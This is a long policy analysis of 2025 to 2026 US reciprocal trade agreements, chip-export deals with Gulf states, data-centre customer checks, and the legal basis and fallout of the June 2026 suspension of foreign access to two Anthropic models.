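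Article 3.2 of the White House's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Hashemite Kingdom* (2026) lets the United States terminate the agreement if Jordan makes a new digital trade deal with a country that "jeopardizes essential U.S. interests". The quoted phrase describes the country rather than the deal, so even a harmless agreement with such a country could trigger the clause. The agreement does not list these countries or provide a way to challenge the American view. A footnote excludes government procurement contracts, and a hospital that subscribed to a Chinese model would not be making a trade agreement.

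The clause adds little legally, because either side can leave the Jordan agreement for any reason on six months' notice. It mainly lets Jordan know in advance which choice would put its tariff treatment at risk.

Taiwan's version is more precise. It applies to a digital trade agreement with a "covered nation", which a US defence procurement law defines as China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. It lets the United States restore the earlier tariff as well as terminate. Malaysia must consult the United States before entering a new digital trade agreement with a country that jeopardises essential American interests, while Indonesia need only "communicate". The United States can still terminate its agreement with either country if that country signs a broader bilateral trade agreement with such a state and consultations fail. The Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership, which links both Malaysia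 and Indonesia to China, does not trigger termination because it already exists.

The export-control clauses require partners to help enforce American rules. Jordan and Malaysia must align their rules with every unilateral US export control and keep their companies from undermining these controls, for example by selling what American companies may not. Indonesia must restrict reexports of American-controlled items unless the exporter shows that BIS has authorised them or that no authorisation is needed. It must also create criminal penalties, share data on such items with the United States and cooperate on checks of who is using them. Taiwan must extend its own controls to intangible technologies, a category that could include model weights sent over a network.

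None of these duties has an exception for controls aimed at the partner itself. If BIS required a licence to send a model's weights to Malaysia, Malaysia's promise of alignment would on its face require it to help enforce that rule, even when the recipient was a Malaysian hospital.

### What the United States promises in return

The American commitments in the agreements with Malaysia, Indonesia, Taiwan and Jordan mostly concern tariffs. The United States also agrees to consider financing for investment projects and to make defence trade easier. Jordan gets market access for its farm goods, Indonesia gets a lower tariff on a set volume of clothing, and Taiwan gets help setting up science parks in the United States.

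None of the four agreements requires the United States to let its companies sell AI models, cloud services or chips to the partner. Each partner must allow data transfers, but the United States has no matching duty. Taiwan obtained a statement that the United States has no measures discriminating against Taiwanese digital services, but the statement makes no promise about future measures and does not cover the services Taiwan buys. In the clauses that CCIA quotes from the other six agreements, the duties on data, source code and discrimination also apply only to the partner.

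Under the agreements, the United States "may" consider a partner's cooperation when it administers export controls, which is the closest they come to promising access. This has not clearly helped partners so far. Malaysia and Indonesia both accepted the alignment duty, but in November 2026 BIS put both on its list of countries whose own companies need a licence for advanced chips.

Unlike the reciprocal agreements, USMCA has a data-flow clause that also binds the United States. When the US government cut off foreign access to two Anthropic models in June 2026, the partners in the reciprocal agreements had no such clause to invoke.

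### Consultation, then tariffs

No arbitrator or panel enforces these agreements. A government that believes its partner has broken a promise should consult the partner "when practicable" and may then "take action in accordance with its law". The enforcement articles that CCIA quotes all work roughly this way, and most add that nothing in the agreement limits either side's freedom to impose further tariffs. Bangladesh's agreement gives only the United States an express right to respond to a breach, by restoring the original tariff on some or all Bangladeshi goods.

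Suppose the agreement with Indonesia were in force and the United States decided that the Health Law's processing rule broke it. American officials would raise the matter, and if Indonesia kept the rule, the United States could put a tariff on Indonesian clothing or furniture, provided an American statute allowed it. Nobody would rule on what "particularly in the financial space" means. On paper, Indonesia has the same right to act. But it sells the United States things that Americans can often buy elsewhere, and the United States has made hardly any digital promises that Indonesia could enforce.

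### Signed, but perhaps not in force

All ten agreements take effect only after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their domestic procedures. Some have a further delay, the longest being 90 days for Indonesia. USTR's *The United States and Cambodia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* describes the Cambodian text as legally binding, but its terms bind the two countries only once it enters into force.

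There is little sign that any of the ten agreements has entered into force. Kelley Drye's *U.S. Signs Trade Deals with Taiwan and Indonesia* reported in February 2026 that the dates for both agreements were still to be announced. Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade policy worldwide, gives no implementation date in *US Administration's commitments under the Agreement between the US and Malaysia* (2025) or in its entry on Cambodia. CCIA's August guide sets out the conditions for all ten agreements but does not report that any pair of governments has met them. A small partner could have completed the steps without much publicity, so these sources do not prove that none is in force.

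On 20 February 2026, the day after Indonesia signed its agreement, the US Supreme Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the legal basis for the reciprocal tariffs, does not authorise tariffs, according to Walczyk (2026), in *Trade Agreement Updates*. The administration replaced the reciprocal tariffs with tariffs under section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, which limits them to 150 days unless Congress extends them. In May the US Court of International Trade struck these down as well, although Walczyk notes that it barred collection from only three importers.

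The ruling undermined a penalty in several agreements. If Malaysia or Indonesia signs a trade agreement that triggers the penalty, the United States may "reimpose" the tariff rate in the executive order of 2 April 2025, but that order can no longer supply the legal authority, so the United States would need another statute. Jordan's agreement, which came after the ruling, lets the United States terminate in the same circumstances but doesn't mention that executive order or reimposing a tariff. The drafters may have dropped the threat because they could no longer rely on it.

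The United States still had enough leverage to sign agreements with new partners. Ecuador had only a framework agreement in early March, according to Opportimes' *The 8 Trade Reconciliation Agreements (ART) signed by the United States* (2026), and later signed a full one. International Trade Insights' *Reciprocal Trade Agreement* (2026) reports that Jordan accepted its obligations in return for a 10% tariff, instead of the 12.5% that some countries may face under a planned American tariff regime on forced labour. Jordan's gain of 2.5 points was a smaller inducement than Taiwan's agreement, made before the ruling, which was to cut its rate from 20% to 15%. Jordan also already had duty-free access for many goods through its free trade agreement of 2000.

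Tariffs under other laws remain a threat. Jordan's preference on future American tariffs excludes those imposed under section 232, the national security tariff law, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *U.S. Signs Trade Agreement with Jordan*. Courts have therefore made American tariff pressure slower and less predictable but have not removed it. The Jakarta Post's *The information technology stakes in the US-Indonesia trade deal* (2026) predicted that the technology clauses would probably endure even if the tariff terms were weakened, and said they could in time change which suppliers Indonesia chooses and how it regulates sensitive infrastructure. That is plausible if the agreement takes effect. Until then, the clauses influence Indonesian policy only as far as officials choose to follow them.

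### Looser frameworks with larger partners

The EU, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom have accepted more limited digital commitments. Britain's Economic Prosperity Deal of May 2025 states that it is not legally binding, and either side can end it by written notice, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Tracking Trump's Trade Deals*. Its digital content, as CCIA quotes it, is a plan to negotiate paperless customs procedures. The EU's framework of August 2025 rules out fees that would make online services pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. It also includes a general promise to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", but by CCIA's account it contains nothing specific on data transfers. India agreed to remove restrictive import licences for information technology goods.

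South Korea went furthest of the four. It undertook to ensure that its digital laws do not discriminate against American companies and to make it easier to send location, reinsurance and personal data abroad. CCIA treats even this as a political commitment. The frameworks therefore give a Korean or European hospital no legal guarantee of access, just as the full agreements give none to a Malaysian one. But these governments have also kept more freedom over their data and over whom they sign agreements with. (Separate deals on chips and investment, some with the same governments, work differently.)

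### The industry's case and the critics' case

CCIA argues that localisation rules often protect local companies and that foreign providers need legal certainty to operate across many countries. It wants the new agreements to become a template for permanent digital trade commitments. The argument has some force for users of AI, because a provider is more likely to offer its best model in a small country if it can serve that country from an existing data centre. The adequacy clauses would remove a legal obstacle to doing so, which would benefit customers as well as CCIA's members.

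Critics object mostly to what the partner countries gave up. In Indonesia, associations and experts warned that the agreement would narrow the government's power to regulate data and digital platforms, according to The Jakarta Post's *US trade push rings alarm on data sovereignty, media control* (2026). The Center of Reform on Economics, an Indonesian think tank, called the agreement a new form of economic exploitation, according to The Jakarta Post's *Data protection at stake in the Indonesia-US trade agreement* (2026). In Bangladesh, an interim government concluded the agreement three days before a parliamentary election, and critics there say it favours the United States, according to Views Bangladesh's *A glance into trade deal between Bangladesh and US*.

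The warning about regulatory power is partly exaggerated, since Indonesia kept the phrase "appropriate protection" in its data clause and the exception for investigations remains. The imbalance is harder to dispute, because a partner gives up some control over its citizens' data and gets no assurance that the American service will stay available.

US pressure may also affect governments that have not signed an agreement. In *Is US Pressure Against Foreign Digital Policy Working?*, Giardini (2025) compared worldwide digital policy in the eight months before and after a February 2025 US memorandum that criticised foreign digital rules. New restrictions on data flows fell by about a quarter, while all recorded policy developments fell by only about 4%, from 2,428 to 2,328. The larger fall in data restrictions suggests that something specific to data rules changed. But this is only one before-and-after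 comparison, and Giardini does not claim that the pressure caused the fall. Governments may have slowed down for other reasons, such as having already passed their main data laws.

Giardini also points out that the duty to consult before signing new digital agreements makes hedging harder. A government that fears losing access to American AI models could reduce the risk by also making a digital agreement with China, so that its hospitals had a second supplier. Jordan or Taiwan could lose its agreement with the United States by doing this. Malaysia would probably have to consult the United States first, and Indonesia would probably have to communicate with it.

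## Technology deals that exchange chips for security commitments, 2025 to 2026

The reciprocal agreements do not promise partners any chips or models. Governments that wanted large numbers of American chips negotiated for them separately, mostly with the Commerce Department, and offered security commitments and often investment in return. These technology deals are much less formal than trade agreements, which governments publish and usually cannot leave without giving notice. The Commerce Department often publishes only a short announcement of a technology deal, and the detailed conditions stay between its officials and the companies that receive the chips. The partner's access depends on export licences or a regulatory exemption, and the United States can change either on its own.

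| Arrangement | Models or only hardware? | What the conditions concern |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, from May 2025 | Chips. American companies may choose to offer models from the data centres | Diversion, who uses the chips, who owns the company |
| Saudi Arabia, from November 2025 | Chips | Security and reporting |
| Qatar, November 2026 | Chips | Physical and remote access, customer checks |
| American AI Exports Program, from July 2025 | Chips, models and applications together | Export-control compliance and cybersecurity |
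| Technology prosperity deals with Britain, Japan and South Korea, 2025 | Neither, only cooperation | No conditions for access, but joint work on testing models |
| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | Mainly the hardware supply chain | Coercion, disruption and unauthorised technology transfer |

### The Emirates and Saudi Arabia

Since October 2023, exporters have needed a licence to ship advanced chips to the Gulf states. President Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in May 2025, in the same week that his administration abandoned the Diffusion Rule. In Abu Dhabi he and the Emirati president unveiled plans for a campus of AI data centres with 5 gigawatts of capacity, starting with 1 gigawatt. G42, an Emirati technology company with links to the state, would build it and run it with American partners. The computing power is "reserved for US hyperscalers and approved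 cloud service providers", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). (Hyperscalers are the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft.)

The National (2025) reported an estimate by Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, that the full campus could support up to 2.5 million of Nvidia's B200 chips, which works out at 2 kilowatts per chip. Al Otaiba (2025) said in *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* that the partners planned 200 megawatts for 2026. At the same ratio, that would run about 100,000 chips.

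The public terms of the UAE deal lacked detail. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* is a four-paragraph summary that refers to "robust US security standards" without describing them. The UAE also agreed to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei and to invest about $1.4 trillion in American energy and AI projects over ten years, according to Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026).

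The first large approvals came six months later, in November 2025, when the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. The department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which BIS monitors. Business Recorder valued 35,000 chips at about $1 billion and reported that Humain had announced plans the same day to buy 600,000, so its approval covered about 6% of the chips it planned to buy.

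Humain has since added capacity. By the end of August 2026, it was serving customers with chips from AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). In October it announced another 84 megawatts of capacity with Nvidia, including 50 for an American customer it did not name, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026).

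The UAE got better terms in July 2026, when BIS moved it into a group made up mostly of NATO members and other allies. The change took effect on 10 July, four days before its official publication, and the law did not require BIS to ask for public comment first. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) removes the licence requirement for sending advanced chips to Emirati government agencies, to G42 and its subsidiary Core42, and to eight American companies (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, but not Anthropic). Other companies can ask to join the list, and the Commerce Secretary must decide within 30 days. The exemption leaves out state-owned corporations, so a hospital run by one would need its own approval before importing chips.

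The approval for G42 and Core42 expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless BIS decides otherwise. If the two have not become American companies by then, they must apply again to stay on the list. The rule does not explain what becoming an American company involves. The condition resembles the November 2026 rule, which exempts American-owned companies from the new licence requirement in Indonesia and four other countries. In both cases the US government relies on its legal authority over the owner of the chips, wherever the chips are.

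The deal could help a hospital in Abu Dhabi use American AI models. Emirati law generally requires health records to stay in the country, so the hospital may not be able to send a patient's history to a model in Virginia. If an American company ran the same model on the new campus, the records could stay in the UAE. But the published terms don't require any developer to offer its best model there, and they don't mention model weights.

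The benefit to neighbouring countries is smaller than the announcement suggests. The Commerce Department expects the campus to offer fast service to the nearly half of the world's population living within 3,200 kilometres, but a signal covers that distance in less than a fiftieth of a second. A doctor who waits several seconds for a model's answer would hardly notice if the data centre were three times as far away. The extra capacity is more useful to her than the location, because a provider short of chips may limit service or raise prices.

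The first phase of the campus should start operating by the end of 2026, according to TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026). The first batch of chips had arrived by July.

### Qatar's 300,000 chips

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department announced an agreement with Qatar's government under which it will authorise exports of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for American-operated data centres in Qatar. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) uses "SI" (super intelligence) because an executive order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in federal documents.

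The deal sets rules on physical access (who can enter the buildings and handle the chips) and remote access (who can use the chips over a network). Operators must also check their customers, and BIS will monitor compliance on an ongoing basis. The announcement gives no further detail on these rules.

It also does not name the chips, so the size of the deal is uncertain. At the price Business Recorder reported for the 2025 approvals, 300,000 chips would cost about $8.6 billion, but the department expects exports worth "tens of billions of dollars". The larger figure probably includes servers and networking equipment, or newer and more expensive chips. QAI's share alone is twice the Diffusion Rule's basic national quota of about 50,000 H100s, and current chips are several times faster than the H100.

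The 300,000 figure is also a ceiling on the exports the department agreed to authorise, and Qatar still has to find sellers, electricity and customers. At 2 kilowatts per chip, 300,000 chips would need about 600 megawatts. The announcement also does not require the American operators, who will have two-thirds of the chips, to serve Qatari users. A hospital in Doha could ask QAI to run an open-weight model, but it could use a closed model from a local data centre only if an American developer chose to offer one there.

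A week later Nvidia said that its partners planned to use more than 200,000 of its chips in Israel by 2030, according to Morningstar's *Israel, Qatar to Get Up to 500,000 U.S.-Made Chips Combined* (2026). Unlike the Qatari deal, this was a company's plan rather than an agreement between governments.

### What a data-centre operator has to check

A know-your-customer rule requires a provider to verify who its customers are. Banks have worked under such rules for decades to prevent money laundering. For computing, the November 2026 rule on rented chips is the best public guide to what the duty involves.

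Suppose a software company registered in Dubai asks to rent 1,000 recent chips from QAI for three months, enough to exceed that rule's threshold. QAI first has to establish that the customer is a real business. The Fudan article describes BIS guidance under which exporters look for a business record from before October 2022, when the chip controls began, and confirm where the money comes from. A company founded last spring with no staff and a large budget would be a warning sign.

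QAI then has to trace the company's ownership. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires data centres to look for "any direct or indirect ownership or control" by persons in Macau or an embargoed country. If the Dubai company belongs to a holding company in the Cayman Islands, QAI must also find out who owns the holding company. If the ultimate parent company is in Shenzhen, the chips can't serve this customer without a licence.

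The customer could also rent the chips to someone else. The rule covers indirect access, so QAI has to ask about resale. A careful operator would also forbid resale in the contract and watch for signs of it, such as payments from an unfamiliar company. QAI also needs a running total for all its customers with Chinese parent companies, because the threshold applies to them together.

Under American export law, an operator can't protect itself by not asking questions, because "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, and regulators can infer it from deliberate ignorance. Buying equipment assembled abroad doesn't help either, because the rule covers foreign-made products containing American chips, however small the chips' share of the value, according to Morrison Foerster. Anyone who knows of a violation may not take part in further transactions involving those chips,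 which could stop a maintenance company from servicing them.

Checks like these can fail when the buyer is a large and apparently legitimate dealer. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes reports that Megaspeed, which Johnson identifies as a Chinese company, made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China. US policymakers are examining the company.

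Even a perfect check of this kind would reveal little about what the customer does with the chips. If the Dubai company had no links to an embargoed country, it could train a model that helps people write malicious software, and its paperwork would still be in order. The rules also don't cover the people who use finished models. A doctor who asks a model a question is a customer of the AI company, which rents the chips.

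### Exporting the whole stack

The American AI Exports Program is the only arrangement in the table designed to supply models. President Trump created it by executive order on 23 July 2025. The Commerce Department invited proposals on 16 March 2026, three days after its draft rule tying chip exports to investment disappeared. Groups of American companies had 90 days from 1 April to propose "full-stack" packages, which cover chips and servers, data storage, AI models, cybersecurity measures, and applications for particular sectors such as health or farming.

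According to the Fudan article, the department accepts two types of consortium. A "pre-set" consortium must cover every layer of the stack and keep a standing offer open to buyers worldwide. An "on-demand" consortium forms for a single opportunity and supplies only the layers needed, which lets smaller companies take part. For example, if Kenya's health ministry wanted a diagnostic assistant for rural clinics, a cloud company, a model developer and a medical software company could bid together. The Commerce Secretary selects the consortia in consultation with the Secretaries of State and Energy, among others. The executive order directs federal lending agencies to support the packages.

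The program gives a buyer no legal right to a model. The executive order requires packages to comply with export controls, so BIS could still refuse a licence for one of the parts. The conditions on the package are about protecting the technology, and a consortium does not have to show that its model gives sound medical advice. Buying everything from one country also adds risk. A government that owns its chips can switch to a Chinese open-weight model on the same machines if it loses access to an American one. Switching would be harder for a government that bought its chips, cloud service, model and medical software as one package, because the parts are designed to work together.

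The United States signed a technology prosperity deal with Britain in September 2025 and similar ones with Japan and South Korea that October. These are non-binding memoranda on cooperation in fields such as AI and quantum computing, and none obliges the United States to sell chips or models. Each one links the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, with the partner's equivalent institute to work on ways of testing models, but no benefit depends on passing a test. In December 2025 the United States paused the British deal because of trade disputes over issues such as Britain's digital services tax and food standards.

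### Pax Silica

The State Department launched Pax Silica on 12 December 2025 as its main initiative on AI and supply-chain security. It covers critical minerals, energy, manufacturing, chips, AI infrastructure and logistics, according to Evertiq (2026). The December declaration refers to promoting "the adoption of trusted technology" (reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential*). The UAE attended the launch but did not sign, and India was absent, according to Asia Times, which describes the initiative as a defence against China. Both countries have since joined.

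On 15 November 2026 Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the UAE and the United States signed a further declaration in San Francisco. They proposed working groups on innovation policy, adoption of advanced AI, supply chains, secure industrial hubs, and technology security. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) notes that the declaration refers to economic coercion and unauthorised technology transfers but does not name China. The declaration does not specify how the governments will carry out their commitments.

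The working group on adoption could eventually help people get access to models, but the money so far is meant for hardware. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund for minerals, manufacturing and semiconductor supply chains, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of this Congress had approved or the department had spent. In August the department offered up to $50 million for a system that verifies where shipments of chips and minerals come from and speeds up trusted ones, starting with Panama's ports and customs, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026). Such a system might make chip smuggling harder, but it would not affect a hospital that uses a model over the internet.

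Joining Pax Silica does not appear to protect a country from export controls. The day after Singapore signed the San Francisco declaration, BIS named it among the five countries whose own companies need licences for advanced chips. Qatar signed the same declaration and received its chip deal eight days later. BIS evidently judges each country independently of what the State Department signs.

### The government's reasons and its critics

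American officials justify the deals mainly on strategic and commercial grounds. In remarks published by the Hudson Institute, Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who leads Pax Silica, described a race for "market share and diffusion" in which American-led systems should become the global default. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described the Abu Dhabi campus in similar terms and said the agreement had strong guarantees against diversion. BIS justified its July 2026 rule by citing the UAE's help against Iran and its investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States. For Qatar, it also cited the American trade surplus.

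Critics of the UAE deal worry most about China. Mattone (2026), in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese*, reports a fear that Emirati operators could rent the computing power to Beijing. *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* (Gulf Times, 2026) reports that the UAE is the only country in its new export-control group outside the multilateral regimes through which governments coordinate their rules on sensitive exports. The worry about rentals was stronger in July than it is now, because the November rule extended BIS's restrictions on particular users and uses to cover large rentals to Chinese companies. Those restrictions still apply to approved companies such as G42, which can import chips without a licence but would need one to rent many of them to a Chinese company. It is unclear whether BIS would detect unlicensed rentals.

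Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the July rule and called for Lutnick to testify about it. In the rule, BIS promised to "favorably review" licence applications involving MGX, an Emirati state-backed investment company. MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance with a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026). The payment does not prove that MGX received a favour, since the UAE had a strong case for good treatment anyway, but BIS gave no reason in the rule for singling out the company.

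The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raises the idea of publishing the security requirements for G42 and Humain. Other governments would then know what they had to offer for similar treatment, and outsiders could judge whether BIS was enforcing the terms. Publication seems right for the general rules, although operators would have good reason to keep the details of their security systems secret.

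The Fudan scholars see the deals as part of a system in which the United States "designs the chips, sets the rules, and captures the rents". They argue that Washington is becoming the gatekeeper for AI infrastructure, and that countries have to choose between advanced computing and control of their own data centres. An operator may lose its customers' trust if it reveals who they are, and may get no chips if it refuses. The scholars also warn that inspections could turn foreign data centres into American "enclaves".

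Much of the criticism in the March 2026 paper concerns the inspections and other terms of the investment draft, which never took effect. Some of it still applies to the Gulf deals, since BIS monitors the operators continuously and G42 must either become American or apply again to keep its place on the list. But the paper gives too little weight to what the partners gain. Once the chips are in Doha or Abu Dhabi, their owner can keep running any open-weight model on them even if the US government stops approving new shipments, a fallback that remote access to a closed model doesn't provide.

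## The suspension of foreign access to two Anthropic models, June 2026

Someone who uses a closed model over a network can lose access suddenly. In June 2026, users of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then the most capable models of the American company Anthropic, lost access after the US Commerce Department forbade the company to serve foreigners without a licence. The department withdrew the order 18 days later. Canada and Mexico already had a treaty clause with the United States against restricting data transfers, so the episode can also be used to test how much such a clause protects users.

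### Eighteen days in June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gives federal agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to fall under the framework. A participating developer can give the government access to such a model up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The order states that its framework does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing models, and it does not mention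 foreign users.

Anthropic launched both models on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public, with safeguards that blocked certain cybersecurity tasks. Mythos 5 had the full abilities, but only selected organisations could use it. Anthropic had also limited an earlier Mythos model to selected organisations in April, warning that its ability to find security flaws made it too risky to distribute widely, according to Fortune (2026).

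At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to have a licence to export, reexport or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". The company faced criminal and civil penalties if it disobeyed, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report reprinted by News Times. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards against misuse. The company considered the flaw minor.

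The export regulations define a foreign person as an organisation incorporated outside the United States or an individual who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. The letter therefore covered a hospital in Toronto, a French student in Boston and some of Anthropic's own engineers.

Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night, including Americans, because it could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, according to The Next Web (2026). Its other models kept working. A provider can usually estimate where a user is, but the letter restricted access by nationality as well as location, and it is hard to tell a Canadian in Chicago from an American there. If the letter had named particular countries, Anthropic could probably have kept the models running for most of the world.

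The shutdown gave many Americans a reason to object. On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), they asked what evidence the department had, whether it had judged other developers' models by the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the order lifted. They wanted an answer by 26 June.

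On that day Lutnick sent Anthropic a second letter. It removed the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, but Fable 5 stayed offline. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time. Anthropic described the approved organisations as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A Canadian engineer at an American power company on the list could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but a Canadian power company could not.

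OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on the same day to a small group of partners whose names it had given the government. It did so at the government's request and called the arrangement short-term, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The result for most foreign users was the same as under the Anthropic letter, but because OpenAI had agreed to a request, there was no licence decision to appeal.

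A government's informal request can break trade law. In 1988 a panel under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the goods treaty that preceded the WTO, examined Japan's requests to its chip makers not to export below certain prices. The requests were not binding, but the panel treated them as export restrictions because the government had put so much pressure on the companies to comply. The GATT covers only goods, though, and using GPT-5.6 over a network is a service.

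On 30 June the Commerce Department withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models. Lutnick said that BIS had reassessed the risk of diversion, according to Fox Business's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively and to cooperate with the government, DW reports. Fable 5 became available worldwide again on 1 July. The order imposing the controls had no end date, and Global Trade Alert's *U.S. Administration suspends foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) lists it as an export measure that the government did not announce as temporary.

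### Two legal grounds

BIS can tell a single company, privately and in writing, that a particular kind of transaction needs a licence, in what exporters call an "is informed" letter. BIS has often used these letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers, and has often followed them with a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). The Anthropic letter therefore took an ordinary form, but no earlier letter had covered every foreigner in the world.

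The letter relied partly on section 744.22 of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will end up with the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The department's best argument is probably that these services could easily reach an online service through an intermediary. For example, a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account through a Canadian company. That would justify strict checks on customers, but it doesn't explain why a Toronto hospital should need a licence. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS some factual basis for its concern, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds unprecedented.

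The other ground was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law that gives BIS most of its powers. The provision allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It fits a new AI model better and isn't limited to particular countries. But the House members pointed out that the same section requires an interagency process and public notice before the department identifies a technology as emerging, and asked whether the department had met those requirements.

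Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). He said "is informed" letters don't go through the same process as licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. That may be a good answer for the intelligence ground, but it is weaker for the emerging-technology ground, where the review requirement comes from the statute.

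### Whether answering a question exports a model

Both grounds apply only to exports, reexports and transfers, so the department also had to treat use of the models over a network as one of these. BIS's opinions on cloud services from 2009 to 2014 had suggested that such use was none of them, and companies had relied on those opinions for years. Mayer Brown adds that Congress was still considering the Remote Access Security Act. That bill would grant power over remote access, which suggests that many members of Congress thought the department lacked it, but doesn't prove that they were right.

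The legal position depends on where the user is. For a foreigner inside the United States, the department had to rely on the deemed-export rule, which applies only if there is a "release" of controlled technology or source code. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a model releases either, because the user sees only the model's answers, not its weights, design or code. BIS itself explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

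The department could reply that a model's answers reveal the model. In distillation, a developer sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has complained that Chinese laboratories do this to its models. The essay compares distillation to reconstructing ordinary software's source code from compiled object code, which an engineer can sometimes do with a lot of work. The deemed-export rule leaves out object code despite that possibility, so distillation probably doesn't make a chat with a model a release either.

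For a user in another country, the department could rely on the basic definition of an export as a transmission out of the United States, since the company sends the model's answer abroad. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein, whom the essay cites, raises the possibility that some answers are controlled technology, such as information needed to develop a restricted item. But this would cover only those answers, and the letter restricted the models as a whole without naming any such item.

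The regulations also exempt software that its owner has made widely available to the public, and according to the essay, Anthropic could plausibly have used this exemption for Fable 5. If letting a foreigner use the model counts as exporting it, then letting the whole public use it should arguably count as publishing it, even though Anthropic kept the weights private. To reject the exemption, the department would have had to explain why access to the model is treated as the model itself under the export rule but not under the exemption.

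The letter's legal basis was strongest for model weights, since most lawyers would probably consider installing Fable 5 in a data centre near Jakarta an export. It was weaker for restricting a doctor in Jakarta who only asks the model questions, and weakest for restricting a foreign student in Boston.

Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could instead publish a rule in a temporary category of its control list, once it has worked out which technical features make a model dangerous. The rule would apply to every developer, and foreign customers could read it before building a service on a model that might be withdrawn.

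### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company that makes litigation software, brought the first challenge. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and has employees in Canada. On 23 June it sued the US government in federal court in Washington and asked the judge to cancel the order. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued the department had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. Legion also argued that a model's answers are informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

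The argument about exceeding powers mattered because the 2018 Act exempts BIS's decisions from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review. A claimant can't simply argue that a decision was unreasonable, and usually has to show that the agency acted outside the statute or violated the Constitution. Legion had a better case than most because the department had never treated remote access this way before. But courts tend to defer to the government on national security, and might have accepted the order as a short emergency measure but not as a permanent one.

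Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. So no court decided whether BIS can control the use of a model over a network. The department can claim that authority again, and another order as short as this one could also end before a judge rules.

### Did the letter breach USMCA?

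Suppose a private, Canadian-owned clinic in Toronto used Fable 5 to summarise patients' histories and lost access on 12 June. Canada could request a panel and argue that the United States had breached article 19.11, the data-flow clause, which protects transfers made for the business of a "covered person".

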